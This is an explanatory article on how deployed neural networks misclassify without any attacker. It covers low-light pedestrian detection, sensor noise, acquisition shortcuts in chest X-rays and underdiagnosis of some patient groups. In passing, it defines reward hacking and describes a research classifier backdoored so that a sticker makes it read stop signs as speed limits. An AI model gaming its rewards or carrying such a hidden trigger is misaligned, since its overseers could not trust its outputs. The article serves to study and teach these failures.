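# Misclassification without an attacker: how ordinary errors of deployed neural networks cause accidents and unequal harm

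## What counts as a non-malicious misclassification

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a set of numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Developers run the network on examples and adjust that arithmetic until the outputs match the right answers often enough. In a classification task, each output number belongs to one possible label. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual rule that the network's answer is the label with the largest number. A misclassification is an answer that differs from the correct label. The term also covers errors in object detection, where a system reports an object that is absent or fails to report one that is present.

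Hospitals use neural networks to analyze scans, police forces use them on photographs of faces, and carmakers use them on video of the road. All of these networks misclassify some inputs. Much of the research on these errors concerns those caused by an attacker. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) counted more than 200 papers on such attacks published over two years. A non-malicious misclassification is one that happens without an attacker, for example because of a dark coat or an unfamiliar scanner.

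### From a pedestrian at dusk to a braking decision

A woman in a dark coat steps onto a road at dusk as a car approaches on low beams. The car has automatic emergency braking. Such a system warns a driver who is about to hit a pedestrian and brakes if necessary, according to *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

Light from the sky and the headlamps reflects off the woman's coat, and a little of it enters the camera. The sensor turns that light into electric charge, cell by cell, and then turns the charge into numbers. Because so little light arrives at dusk, the camera must either expose each frame for longer, which blurs anything that moves, or amplify the weak signal, which also amplifies its random fluctuations. Image-processing software then brightens the shadows and smooths away the grain, but the smoothing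 may also remove part of the faint edge between the coat and the road. The network receives this processed picture and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a numerical score for that label. Finally, software compares each score with a threshold that engineers have chosen. Only boxes that score above it go on to the part of the system that estimates the time to impact and triggers the brakes.

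Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman's box would score 0.62 in good light but scores 0.41 at dusk, and that the threshold is 0.5. In good light the system reports a pedestrian. At dusk it reports nothing, so the braking software does not respond to her, even though no component has broken. "Pedestrian" may still be the highest-scoring label for that patch of the image, in which case she goes unreported only because the score is below the threshold. Raw scores need not match real frequencies, so 0.41 does not mean a 41 per cent chance that a person is there. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, fit a second model to a detector's outputs to estimate that chance.

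The missed woman is a false negative, meaning that the system failed to detect something that was there. Reporting a pedestrian where there was only a shadow would have been a false positive. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 makes the system detect the woman, but it also makes it report every shadow and signpost that scores between 0.4 and 0.5. Taylor and colleagues measured this trade-off on real road images, using an existing detector without changing it. They set a threshold on clear days so that the detector would miss, on average, no more than a fifth of the objects in an image. At night, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent with the same threshold. Thresholds set separately for night conditions brought the misses back within the limit, but the detector then produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

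Poor light does not always lower scores. In *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026), a camera check confirms or rejects obstacles that a radar has detected. At one fixed threshold, the check confirmed every real obstacle in 92 evening cases, but its precision, the share of confirmations that were right, fell from about 0.77 by day to 0.27. Street lamps and reflective surfaces had added spurious edges to the image. *PaniCar* (2025) tested four detectors on footage of a car filmed as daylight faded into darkness. In the dark, the scores stayed high when the car's emergency lighting was off but became unstable when it was on. The fall from 0.62 to 0.41 is therefore one possible effect of dusk, and the effect depends on the detector and on what else is in the scene.

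The network learns the score but not the threshold. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) treats the threshold as a setting that engineers must fix after training. It proposes as an upper limit the threshold at which the detector misses the fewest pedestrians in the foreground, whom the paper counts as the safety-critical ones. It is still an open question how close to zero any threshold can bring those misses.

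A wrong label is also different from a wrong action. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the service departs from what it should be. Here, the noise in the dim image is a fault, the missing label is an error and the absent braking is a failure. Many errors never lead to a failure. If the woman scores 0.55 two frames later, for example, the car may still stop in time. Avižienis and colleagues add that an external fault usually does harm only if the system already has an internal weakness. Dusk, for instance, matters most for a car whose network saw few night scenes in training.

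### Errors without an adversary

A misclassification is non-malicious when nobody shaped the input, the data or the model in order to cause the error. In the dusk example, human choices such as buying a cheap camera and setting the cut-off at 0.5 contributed to the missed pedestrian, but the error is non-malicious because nobody made those choices to cause it. Avižienis and colleagues likewise define malicious faults as those that people introduce with the objective of harming the system or altering how it functions. They class every other human-made fault as non-malicious, even when it results from a foolish decision. Three sources of non-malicious errors recur across cameras, scanners and face recognition.

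Sensor noise is random variation that the measuring device adds to the signal. Two photographs of a motionless scene, a fraction of a second apart, differ slightly in almost every pixel. In bright light the differences are small beside the signal. At dusk they are not, and the woman in the coat may score 0.41 in one frame and 0.52 in the next although nothing in front of the car has changed. (How much noise it takes to flip a label depends on how near the input lies to the boundary between two labels, which is also what an attacker exploits.)

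An acquisition artefact is a systematic trace of how, where or with what equipment the data were captured, rather than of what they show. For example, a hospital might X-ray its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine and everyone else in the radiology department. The portable images look different, and a network trained on the hospital's images can learn to predict pneumonia fairly well from that difference. It will then mislabel patients at a second hospital that uses portable machines for everybody. Averaging many images would remove noise but not this trace.

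A problem statement is ill-posed when the input does not determine the answer, or when the target is not a well-defined property. For example, a network might be asked to judge from a single photograph whether a man standing at a kerb is about to cross. A man waiting for a gap in the traffic and a man waiting for a bus can stand in the same posture, and no amount of training will enable the network to distinguish two identical pictures, but it will still return a label. Avižienis and colleagues also recognise that a service can comply with its written specification and still be unacceptable because the specification was wrong, and that people may discover this only from the consequences. When the target is not a real property, the definition of misclassification is harder to apply because there is no correct label for the output to differ from, and the harm comes from people acting as though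 there were one.

### The Microsoft and Harvard taxonomy

The best-known catalogue of both accidental and hostile failures is by Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft and Harvard. They list eleven intentional failures, in which an active adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones, in which a system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The second definition suits some entries, such as reward hacking, in which a system that learns from rewards finds an unintended way to collect them. It fits a missed pedestrian poorly, unless "formally correct" means only that the software ran as its developers wrote it.

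Reward hacking and a companion entry, side effects, concern systems that learn to act. The other four bear on classification:

| Failure mode | Meaning | Example in the taxonomy | What the entry names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | The system cannot adapt to conditions unlike those of its training or testing | A simulated agent that had learned to avoid lava fails once researchers move the lava slightly | A mismatch between two environments |
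| Natural adversarial example | The system gets an unaltered input wrong | Confusing inputs that researchers find by searching for hard cases | A symptom |
| Common corruption | The system cannot handle tilt, zoom, noise and the like | Image recognition worsens under fog, noise or a change of brightness | A condition of the input |
| Incomplete testing | Developers did not test in realistic conditions | The wind knocks down a stop sign | An omission by developers |

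The last column shows where the list is weakest. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Pai (2019) observed that many of the entries are failure modes of a software component, while others belong to the process of developing it and so could cause the first kind. He asked whether it was common to combine the two. The point holds. If developers test a network only in sunshine and it then misses a sign in fog, the error falls under common corruption, distributional shift and incomplete testing, so a tally of accidents by failure mode would depend on which heading the person counting chose. This makes the categories less useful for distinguishing causes, which is what Kumar and colleagues hoped policy makers would use them for.

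Later catalogues have dealt with this in different ways. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) keeps separate lists for what a system was meant to achieve, how its makers built it, and the technical reasons it failed, so "face recognition" and "distributional bias" can both describe the same incident. The older vocabulary has spread anyway, and *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives four of the six terms as its examples of unintentional failure. Microsoft itself has since begun to sort failures by what they damage. Its *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) separates security failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which often harm users or society, for instance by giving some users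 worse service than others. This division is useful to a firm deciding which team should respond, but less useful for explaining a wrong label, because it starts from the damage rather than the cause.

### Hard cases of intent

Suppose snow covers a stop sign and a network labels the image "no sign". If the octagon is still visible, this is a non-malicious misclassification. If the snow hides the sign completely, the image doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer, so the error belongs with the ill-posed questions. A sharper camera would not help, but a map might. In the taxonomy's example of a fallen stop sign, no sign is in view, so "no sign" is the correct label and the network has not misclassified anything when the car drives through the junction.

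Suppose teenagers paste stickers over a stop sign for fun, and a passing car's network reads it as a speed limit. They have altered the input and probably broken the law, but the misclassification counts as non-malicious because they did not intend to mislead a network. If they had used the same stickers to make cars run the junction, it would be malicious, even if they did it for amusement. Kumar and colleagues describe a laboratory counterpart, in which researchers built a classifier with a hidden trigger that made it read stop signs as speed limits whenever a special sticker was present. An investigator who had only a photograph of the sign could not tell these cases apart.

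Clothing raises the same difficulty. The taxonomy counts eyewear designed to defeat face recognition as an attack, but a person who dresses to be seen and thereby confuses a detector is not attacking it. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk, varying its clothes and the street lighting, with at most three trials in each condition. When the dummy wore black with reflective strips at the joints and limbs, which help human drivers recognise a person, the Honda and the Mazda did not slow in any trial. Both had slowed for the same dummy in plain black under at least some lighting. The Subaru avoided a collision in every trial but one. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken the human outline into segments, but they measured braking and not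 the networks' labels, so misclassification is the likely explanation but was not observed. If the explanation is right, the case counts as non-malicious, and it is troubling because road workers wear similar strips for protection.

If a supplier knew of a weakness and shipped the product anyway, the resulting errors are still non-malicious, because foreseeing an error is different from intending it. Avižienis and colleagues include deliberate non-malicious faults in their classification, describing them as bad decisions that generally come from trade-offs over performance or cost. But they assume that the people who made these decisions did not realise at the time that the consequence was a fault. They also separate accident from incompetence, which a board of inquiry or a court may have to establish. A supplier who did realise that the consequence was a fault does not fit comfortably into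 any of these classes. Calling an error non-malicious therefore does not mean that no one is to blame for it.

The cause of an error, the intent behind it and any negligence require different evidence and different remedies. Engineers need to know the cause to repair the system, and reflective strips confuse a detector in the same way whether or not its maker had been warned. Intent matters for testing because testers can sample snow and coats as often as they ordinarily occur, whereas an attacker searches for the rare input that fails. A low error rate on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence about how the network will perform under attack. Negligence depends on what people knew and what they could reasonably have done, which can't be determined from the network's scores, nor can any legal responsibility that may follow.

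An open American investigation shows why the last of these matters. The road-safety regulator NHTSA is examining Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) concerns the system's potential failure to detect that reduced visibility has degraded its performance and to warn the driver in time. Such a failure would be a false negative about the system's own visibility. A summary by NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 that relays a report by Electrek, states that the regulator has also demanded everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", since it may show what the company knew about relying on cameras alone. The inquiry has not established that Tesla knew of the problem. Even if it did, the sun glare and fog in those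 crashes would still be the cause, and Tesla's knowledge would not make anyone an attacker.

A car can also hit something it has detected correctly. In one test drive by Cruise, the former self-driving division of General Motors, the software correctly registered a dummy the size of a small child, yet the car's wing mirror hit the dummy at 28 mph (45 km/h). The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* reports, based on internal documents obtained by The Intercept, that Cruise knew its cars had trouble detecting children and kept them on the street. According to Electrek, Cruise replied that the risk of a collision with a child had been about one in 300 million miles, that it had since improved on this, and that no such collision had occurred on the road.

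## Sensor noise: random error in the measurement

Sensor noise is the easiest of the three sources to calculate because physics determines the size of much of it. Some of the noise comes from the light itself and the rest from the camera.

### From light to stored numbers

Light reaches the cells of a camera sensor as separate particles, photons, at random moments. A cell that collects 10,000 photons per exposure on average may collect 10,080 in one frame and 9,930 in the next. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual description of independent random arrivals, in which the variance equals the mean, as *Physiological Imaging* (2023) explains for the common CMOS type of sensor. The typical fluctuation is the square root of the variance, so for an average of N photons the signal-to-noise ratio is

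N / √N = √N

Cutting the light from 10,000 photons to 2,500 halves the signal-to-noise ratio, from 100 to 50. A cell that receives 100 photons from a dark coat at dusk has a ratio of 10, so its reading typically varies by a tenth between frames. Dark skin reflects less light than pale skin, so its ratio is also lower, which may contribute to unequal error rates in face recognition. Photon noise would remain even in a perfect sensor, as *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) points out. The only remedy is to collect more light, with a brighter lamp, a longer exposure or a larger sensor.

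The electronics also add noise. Photons free electrons in each cell, and the camera converts that charge into a voltage, amplifies it and rounds it to a whole number. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) adds three terms to photon noise: read noise from the circuits, an error shared by all cells in a row, and quantisation noise from the rounding. Read noise does not shrink as the light fades, so it matters most in dim light. Suppose it amounts to 5 electrons and every photon frees one electron. At 10,000 photons, it raises the total fluctuation from 100 to 100.1. At 25 photons, it raises the fluctuation from 5 to about 7, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 5 to 3.5. Rounding errors are also small until software brightens the shadows, which multiplies them along with the signal and the other noise.

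Some of what engineers call noise is not random from frame to frame. *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors*, a review by Konnik and Welsh (2014), also covers fixed-pattern noise, which arises because some cells respond differently from their neighbours. This noise repeats in every frame, so it behaves more like an acquisition artefact. JPEG compression is another mixed case. It discards fine detail to save space and always turns the same picture into the same file, but it also reshapes any random grain in the picture.

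### How noise moves a score across a threshold

In the dusk example, the woman's box scored 0.62 in good light, against a threshold of 0.5. Suppose that 0.62 is an average, and that noise makes the score vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.06. The threshold is then two standard deviations below the average, so the system misses her in about 2 per cent of frames. If the noise doubles and the standard deviation doubles with it, the threshold is only one standard deviation below the average, and the system misses her in about 16 per cent of frames, even though her average score has not changed.

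At dusk, her score averages 0.41 with the original spread, so it exceeds the threshold in about 7 per cent of frames. If the noise in each frame is independent, the chance of at least one detection in ten frames is about a half. Software that combines frames can therefore compensate for some noise, but more frames won't raise the average score. In a real network, noise usually changes the average too, because the network does not respond to grain proportionally.

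### Why a rare random error implies a nearby one

The same reasoning works for a whole image. An image with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space, and the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) uses this geometry to connect a network's errors on images with random noise to adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

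Take an image that the network labels correctly, and suppose that the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat and lies at distance d. Now add Gaussian noise, an independent bell-curve error with standard deviation s, to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. Gaussian noise of this kind is equally strong in every direction, so that part is a single bell-curve number with standard deviation s, however many pixels there are. The network makes an error when that number exceeds d. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, the error rate m is

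m = Φ(−d / s)

Applying the inverse function to both sides gives Φ⁻¹(m) = −d / s, and therefore

d = −s · Φ⁻¹(m)

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, s = 0.1 and the error rate is 1 per cent. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the clean image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values, so a typical noisy image is s√n = 0.1 × 388, or about 39, from the clean one. That is about 167 times as far away as the nearest error. A change of 0.23 spread evenly over all the values would alter each by less than a sixth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

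Noise moves the image a long way, but almost all of that movement runs parallel to the boundary, whereas an attacker needs only a short step straight towards it. Random and adversarial errors can therefore lie in the same region of misclassified images, and small adversarial changes need no special explanation once a network makes any errors in noise. For the nearest error to be at a distance of 1, the error rate in this noise would have to be below one in 10²³, which is too low for any random test to confirm. The 1 per cent error rate is the figure that matters for the woman in the dark coat, because nobody is searching for the error at a distance of 0.23.

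Real boundaries are curved, so the formula cannot guarantee how far the clean image is from the nearest error. That error could be farther away than predicted if the boundary wraps around the image, or much closer if a thin spike of wrongly labelled inputs extends towards it. When Ford and colleagues tested several networks at an error rate of 1 per cent, the distance was close to the flat-boundary prediction for most images. In one case, noise caused a picture of a panda to be labelled "miniature poodle" 0.1 per cent of the time. The formula predicted that the nearest input with that label would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. One network, trained on handwritten digits to resist attacks, did not fit the pattern because it resisted small changes but did no better in noise.

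A weaker result holds for a boundary of any shape. If the noise is Gaussian and m is below one half, half of the *noisy* images lie within −s · Φ⁻¹(m) of an error. Both results assume equal and independent noise in every pixel value, but photon noise grows with brightness, and image processing spreads noise between neighbouring pixels.

### ImageNet-C and its successors

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, for years the standard test of ordinary image damage. They used a computer to apply 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities, to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Three of the corruptions are noise. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, shot noise imitates photon noise, and impulse noise imitates bit errors. The others are four kinds of blur, four conditions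 they class as weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital changes such as JPEG compression.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, an older one. If E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five severities of a corruption c, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's, the corruption error is

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

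The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. Suppose a network's error rates at the five severities add up to 250 points and AlexNet's add up to 375, giving a corruption error of 67 per cent. If the network gets 25 per cent of clean images wrong and AlexNet 45 per cent, subtracting those errors at each severity leaves 125 points against 150, or 83 per cent. This relative measure shows how much damage the corruption itself does.

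ResNet-50, a newer network, had an mCE of 76.7 per cent, and scored between 80 and 83 per cent on the three kinds of noise. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change between AlexNet and the ResNet family on the relative measure. The newer networks made fewer errors on damaged images mainly because they made fewer errors on all images.

Later models have done better on ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its general-purpose image network, also called DINOv3, had the best robustness on the benchmark of those it compared. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's highest severity because it often hides the object, and an error on such an image belongs with the questions that the data cannot answer. Two successors, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC, add new corruptions. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested a small network that had been sped up by merging parts of the image. The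 network labelled 50 per cent of images correctly under the most severe blue noise, which is fine-grained, but 66 per cent under brownish noise, which is coarser. A single figure for "robustness to noise" therefore depends on how fine-grained the tester's chosen noise is.

### Current models

Much recent testing concerns vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 of them under 133 kinds and degrees of image damage. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, the strongest shot noise lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 and the InternVL3.5 models by 12 to 13 percentage points, but that of the Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 models by only 5 to 6. Strong JPEG compression lowered the accuracy of Qwen and InternVL by less than one point. Changes to the image's geometry did more damage.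 A resampling operation reduced accuracy by up to 34 points, and mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, reduced it by 8 on average, compared with 1.6 for severe darkening.

The small loss from darkening is poor evidence of how models perform at dusk. Software that darkens a finished photograph dims the signal and its noise together, whereas a camera at dusk collects fewer photons, so its signal-to-noise ratio is worse. A small loss can also mean that a model was not using the image much. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions, removing the picture lowered the models' scores by only 12 points on average, compared with 47 on MMBench.

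On some narrower tasks, commercial models have performed almost as well on noisy or low-quality images as on others. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to describe scientific figures, and found that noise had a negligible effect while rotation lowered performance by 19.4 points on the paper's quality score. In *RobustMAD* (2026), a test of industrial inspection, Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.8 per cent overall and 93.0 on low-quality images, such as blurred or dim ones, while GPT-5 Nano scored 82.3 and 79.6. Charts and factory parts are easier subjects than a dark coat on a dark road, so these results do not show how such models would perform there.

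Results were worse for medical images. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models on scans with noise and 17 other kinds of damage. Three radiologists set the severity levels so that a diagnosis remained possible. Accuracy fell as the damage grew, but the models' confidence, measured by how consistently they repeated an answer, stayed high. A hospital that sends only low-confidence answers to a doctor would miss many of these errors.

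Engineers can notice the damage from noise without knowing the correct labels, by measuring how far the noise moves the list of numbers with which a network represents an image. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this movement in general-purpose networks for nine common image changes, including Gaussian noise. Average accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the movement. Transformers, the newer of the two designs tested, showed less movement than ResNets of similar size.

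### Tests with real cameras

A photographer sets the exposure time with the shutter and the amplification with the ISO setting. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) explains that a wider aperture, or lens opening, admits more light but keeps less of the scene in focus. Tests that vary these three settings capture effects that software can only imitate, but they mix the effects of noise with those of blur and exposure.

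For *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) took 37,558 photographs of 100 simple scenes of everyday objects at two light levels, roughly those of an overcast day and twilight. Only 2 of the 23 image classifiers they tested did about as well on these as on ImageNet. Many photographs of the same scene look almost identical but were taken with different camera settings, for instance a short exposure at high ISO and a long one at low ISO. Even the five best classifiers were inconsistent on nearly a tenth of such scenes, so the flickering label in the dusk example also occurs with photographs from a real camera.

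Kotseruba and Tsotsos showed 43 volunteers some of the pictures for a fifth of a second each. On well-exposed pictures the volunteers' accuracy was 89 per cent, against 80 per cent for the best vision-language model. On the darkest pictures the volunteers did no better than chance, while the models' accuracy fell less. One large classifier still named the object in over 70 per cent of nearly black images. A network may therefore have enough signal to recognise an object in a picture that is too dark for a person to make out at a glance.

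*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced Lens, a method that chooses camera settings to suit the network, and a benchmark of printed ImageNet pictures photographed again under varied light. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026), Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues repeated the test with 20 of the pictures in four new set-ups. On the original photographs, 12 classifiers averaged 28 per cent accuracy with automatic exposure and 49 per cent with Lens. The advantage of Lens disappeared in all four new set-ups. Printing the pictures larger, with the same camera settings, raised accuracy with automatic exposure from 54 to 86 per cent. Much of the apparent difficulty of such a benchmark can therefore come from the size of the prints.

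Yuan and colleagues also photographed four real objects. Accuracy was 62.5 per cent with automatic exposure and 97.9 per cent with the best setting. The gap suggests that better camera control could prevent many errors, but it overstates how many, because the best setting was chosen from 288 after the fact, using the right answers.

### Training on corrupted data

The obvious remedy is to train the network on noisy images. Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise of varying strength to the training images of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, averaged over the five severity levels of ImageNet-C.

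| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 67.5 |
| Gaussian noise, then saved as JPEG | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Altered brightness | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Altered contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 |

The noise-trained network's gain on Gaussian noise carried over to shot noise, but its accuracy fell in fog. Most of the gain vanished when the noisy pictures went through light JPEG compression, which people can hardly see. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, compression cut the network's accuracy from 57 to 10 per cent. Many cameras compress their pictures, so a network trained on artificial noise may improve much less in use than in the laboratory.

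Noise also makes learning harder. On a set of small photographs, Ford and colleagues trained a network that labelled 99.9 per cent of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5 per cent of new images with the same noise, whereas an ordinary network scored 95 per cent on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how well networks handle types of damage absent from their training data. Earlier studies had also found that training on one kind of blur did not protect against others.

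Broader training methods have had milder drawbacks. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained on images altered in many different ways labelled 64 per cent of the small prints correctly under automatic exposure, against 20 per cent for the ordinary version. On the large prints, which were clearer, it scored 71 per cent and the ordinary version 70. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) trained vision-language models to repair corrupted internal representations of images. Severe noise then lowered a model's score on one set of questions by 3.1 points instead of 4.5, but scores on clean images fell slightly on another set.

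Engineers must also decide how much noise to add to training images. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on simple images, such as handwritten digits, with a share of the pixels replaced at random. The networks did best when the training images were about as noisy as the test images. Even with 80 per cent of the training pixels replaced, they labelled roughly 70 per cent or more of clean images correctly. But under very heavy noise they used a cruder rule, in effect comparing each image with the average image of each class. The noise in a car camera's images varies between day and night, so no single level of training noise will suit them all.

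## Acquisition artefacts: when the network reads how the data were captured

Unlike sensor noise, an acquisition artefact does not vary at random from one image to the next. If a technician's metal marker lies in the corner of every X-ray from one ward, a network can learn to recognise it. When the marker tends to accompany a disease, learning it raises the network's accuracy on that hospital's images while making the network less safe to use elsewhere. An artefact can also accompany a group of people, for instance if a hospital X-rays one group more often in bed, and the resulting errors then fall mainly on that group. (The exposure of a photographed face is a similar case.)

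### How a network learns a shortcut

In this invented example, a hospital has 10,000 labelled chest X-rays. It took 2,000 of them with a portable machine, which it uses for its sickest patients, and 40 per cent of those patients had pneumonia. It took the other 8,000 in the radiology department, where 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia.

A network can learn to recognise a portable chest X-ray more easily than pneumonia, which appears as a faint shadow that varies from patient to patient. In a portable image, the X-rays usually pass through the chest from front to back instead of back to front, which makes the heart look larger, and there may be a marker in the corner. If pneumonia is more common in portable images, the network can reduce its errors early in training by raising the pneumonia score of every portable image. The training procedure does not distinguish this improvement from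 one based on the lungs.

As training continues, the network combines the machine with what the lungs show. The odds of pneumonia are 40 to 60, or 0.67, for a portable image and 5 to 95, or 0.053, for a department image. Now suppose a patient's lungs show a doubtful shadow that is twice as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. The shadow doubles the odds, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them into a probability:

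portable image: 1.33 / 2.33 = 57 per cent

department image: 0.105 / 1.105 = 10 per cent

With a threshold of 50 per cent, the network classifies the first patient as having pneumonia but not the second, although their lungs look the same. Within this hospital the difference is justified, because sicker patients are imaged on the portable machine. If developers set aside a random tenth of the images for testing, those images will contain the same association, and the network will do better on them than one that used only the lungs.

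A second hospital uses portable machines for everybody, and 12 per cent of its patients have pneumonia, the same share as in the first hospital overall. A patient there with the doubtful shadow has a 21 per cent chance of pneumonia, but the network still estimates 57 per cent and raises many false alarms. At a third hospital, with the same share of pneumonia but no portable machine, the network estimates 10 per cent for every patient with the shadow and misses those who have pneumonia. The machine is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task and fails elsewhere.

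### Hospitals, drains and pen marks

Radiology accounted for 671 of the 882 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved by May 2024, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) had already studied shortcuts in X-ray networks in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They took 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems and tested how well networks trained at some of them worked at others. According to the review *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023), the networks predicted pneumonia by learning where an X-ray came from. If pneumonia is common at one hospital and rare at another, the hospital's identity is a good predictor. Pooling images from several hospitals, which developers do to make the data more varied, can therefore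 create a shortcut that no single hospital's data contained. The review adds that networks built to detect COVID-19 also learned to recognise the institution.

Treatment also leaves traces in images. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which appears on later X-rays as a tube. A network trained on such images can score well by detecting tubes, but it will then miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

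In dermatology, a network may respond to surgical pen marks on the skin. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes an earlier experiment on a network that distinguished moles from melanomas. The network labelled several harmless moles as more suspicious when there were pen marks beside them, and its specificity, the share of harmless moles it labelled correctly, fell significantly. The likely reason is that doctors mark the spots that worry them.

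In these cases the shortcut is a visible object. Many traces of how the data were captured are harder to see, and some of the most disputed evidence on medical networks concerns whether such traces make the networks miss disease more often in some patient groups than in others.

### Who gets a false all-clear

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three public collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined. The collections came from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR), Stanford Hospital (CheXpert) and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (ChestX-ray14). Together they held 707,626 images of 129,819 patients. Each network scored an image for a list of diseases and for "no finding", meaning none of them. One threshold for all patients turned the "no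 finding" score into a decision.

The study's main measure was the underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients in a group whom the network labels "no finding". If Y is 1 for a patient with no finding and 0 for an ill one, and Ŷ is the network's answer, the rate for group s is

P(Ŷ = 1 | s, Y = 0)

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues averaged the results of five networks trained from different random starting points. In the Boston data, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. Women and younger patients also had higher rates in the Stanford data and the combined data. Only the Boston collection recorded race and insurance, so the racial comparison comes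 from one hospital.

The groups with more false all-clears had fewer false alarms. Random mistakes would have raised both, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the networks selectively underdiagnosed those groups. They suspected that the networks had learned an existing bias in care, because software had extracted the labels from doctors' reports. If doctors had overlooked disease more often in Black patients, the networks would have learned to do the same.

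### Race in the image

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, tested whether a network could tell a patient's self-reported race from a medical image alone. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random image from a group than to a random image from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Networks trained to recognise race from chest X-rays reached 0.94 to 0.99, and 0.96 to 0.98 on collections from other hospitals. For mammograms the AUC was 0.81. Radiologists generally believe the task is almost impossible.

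Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the cue. They tried to predict race from each suspected explanation without the image:

| Information used | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | up to 0.65 |
| The chest X-ray itself | above 0.95 |

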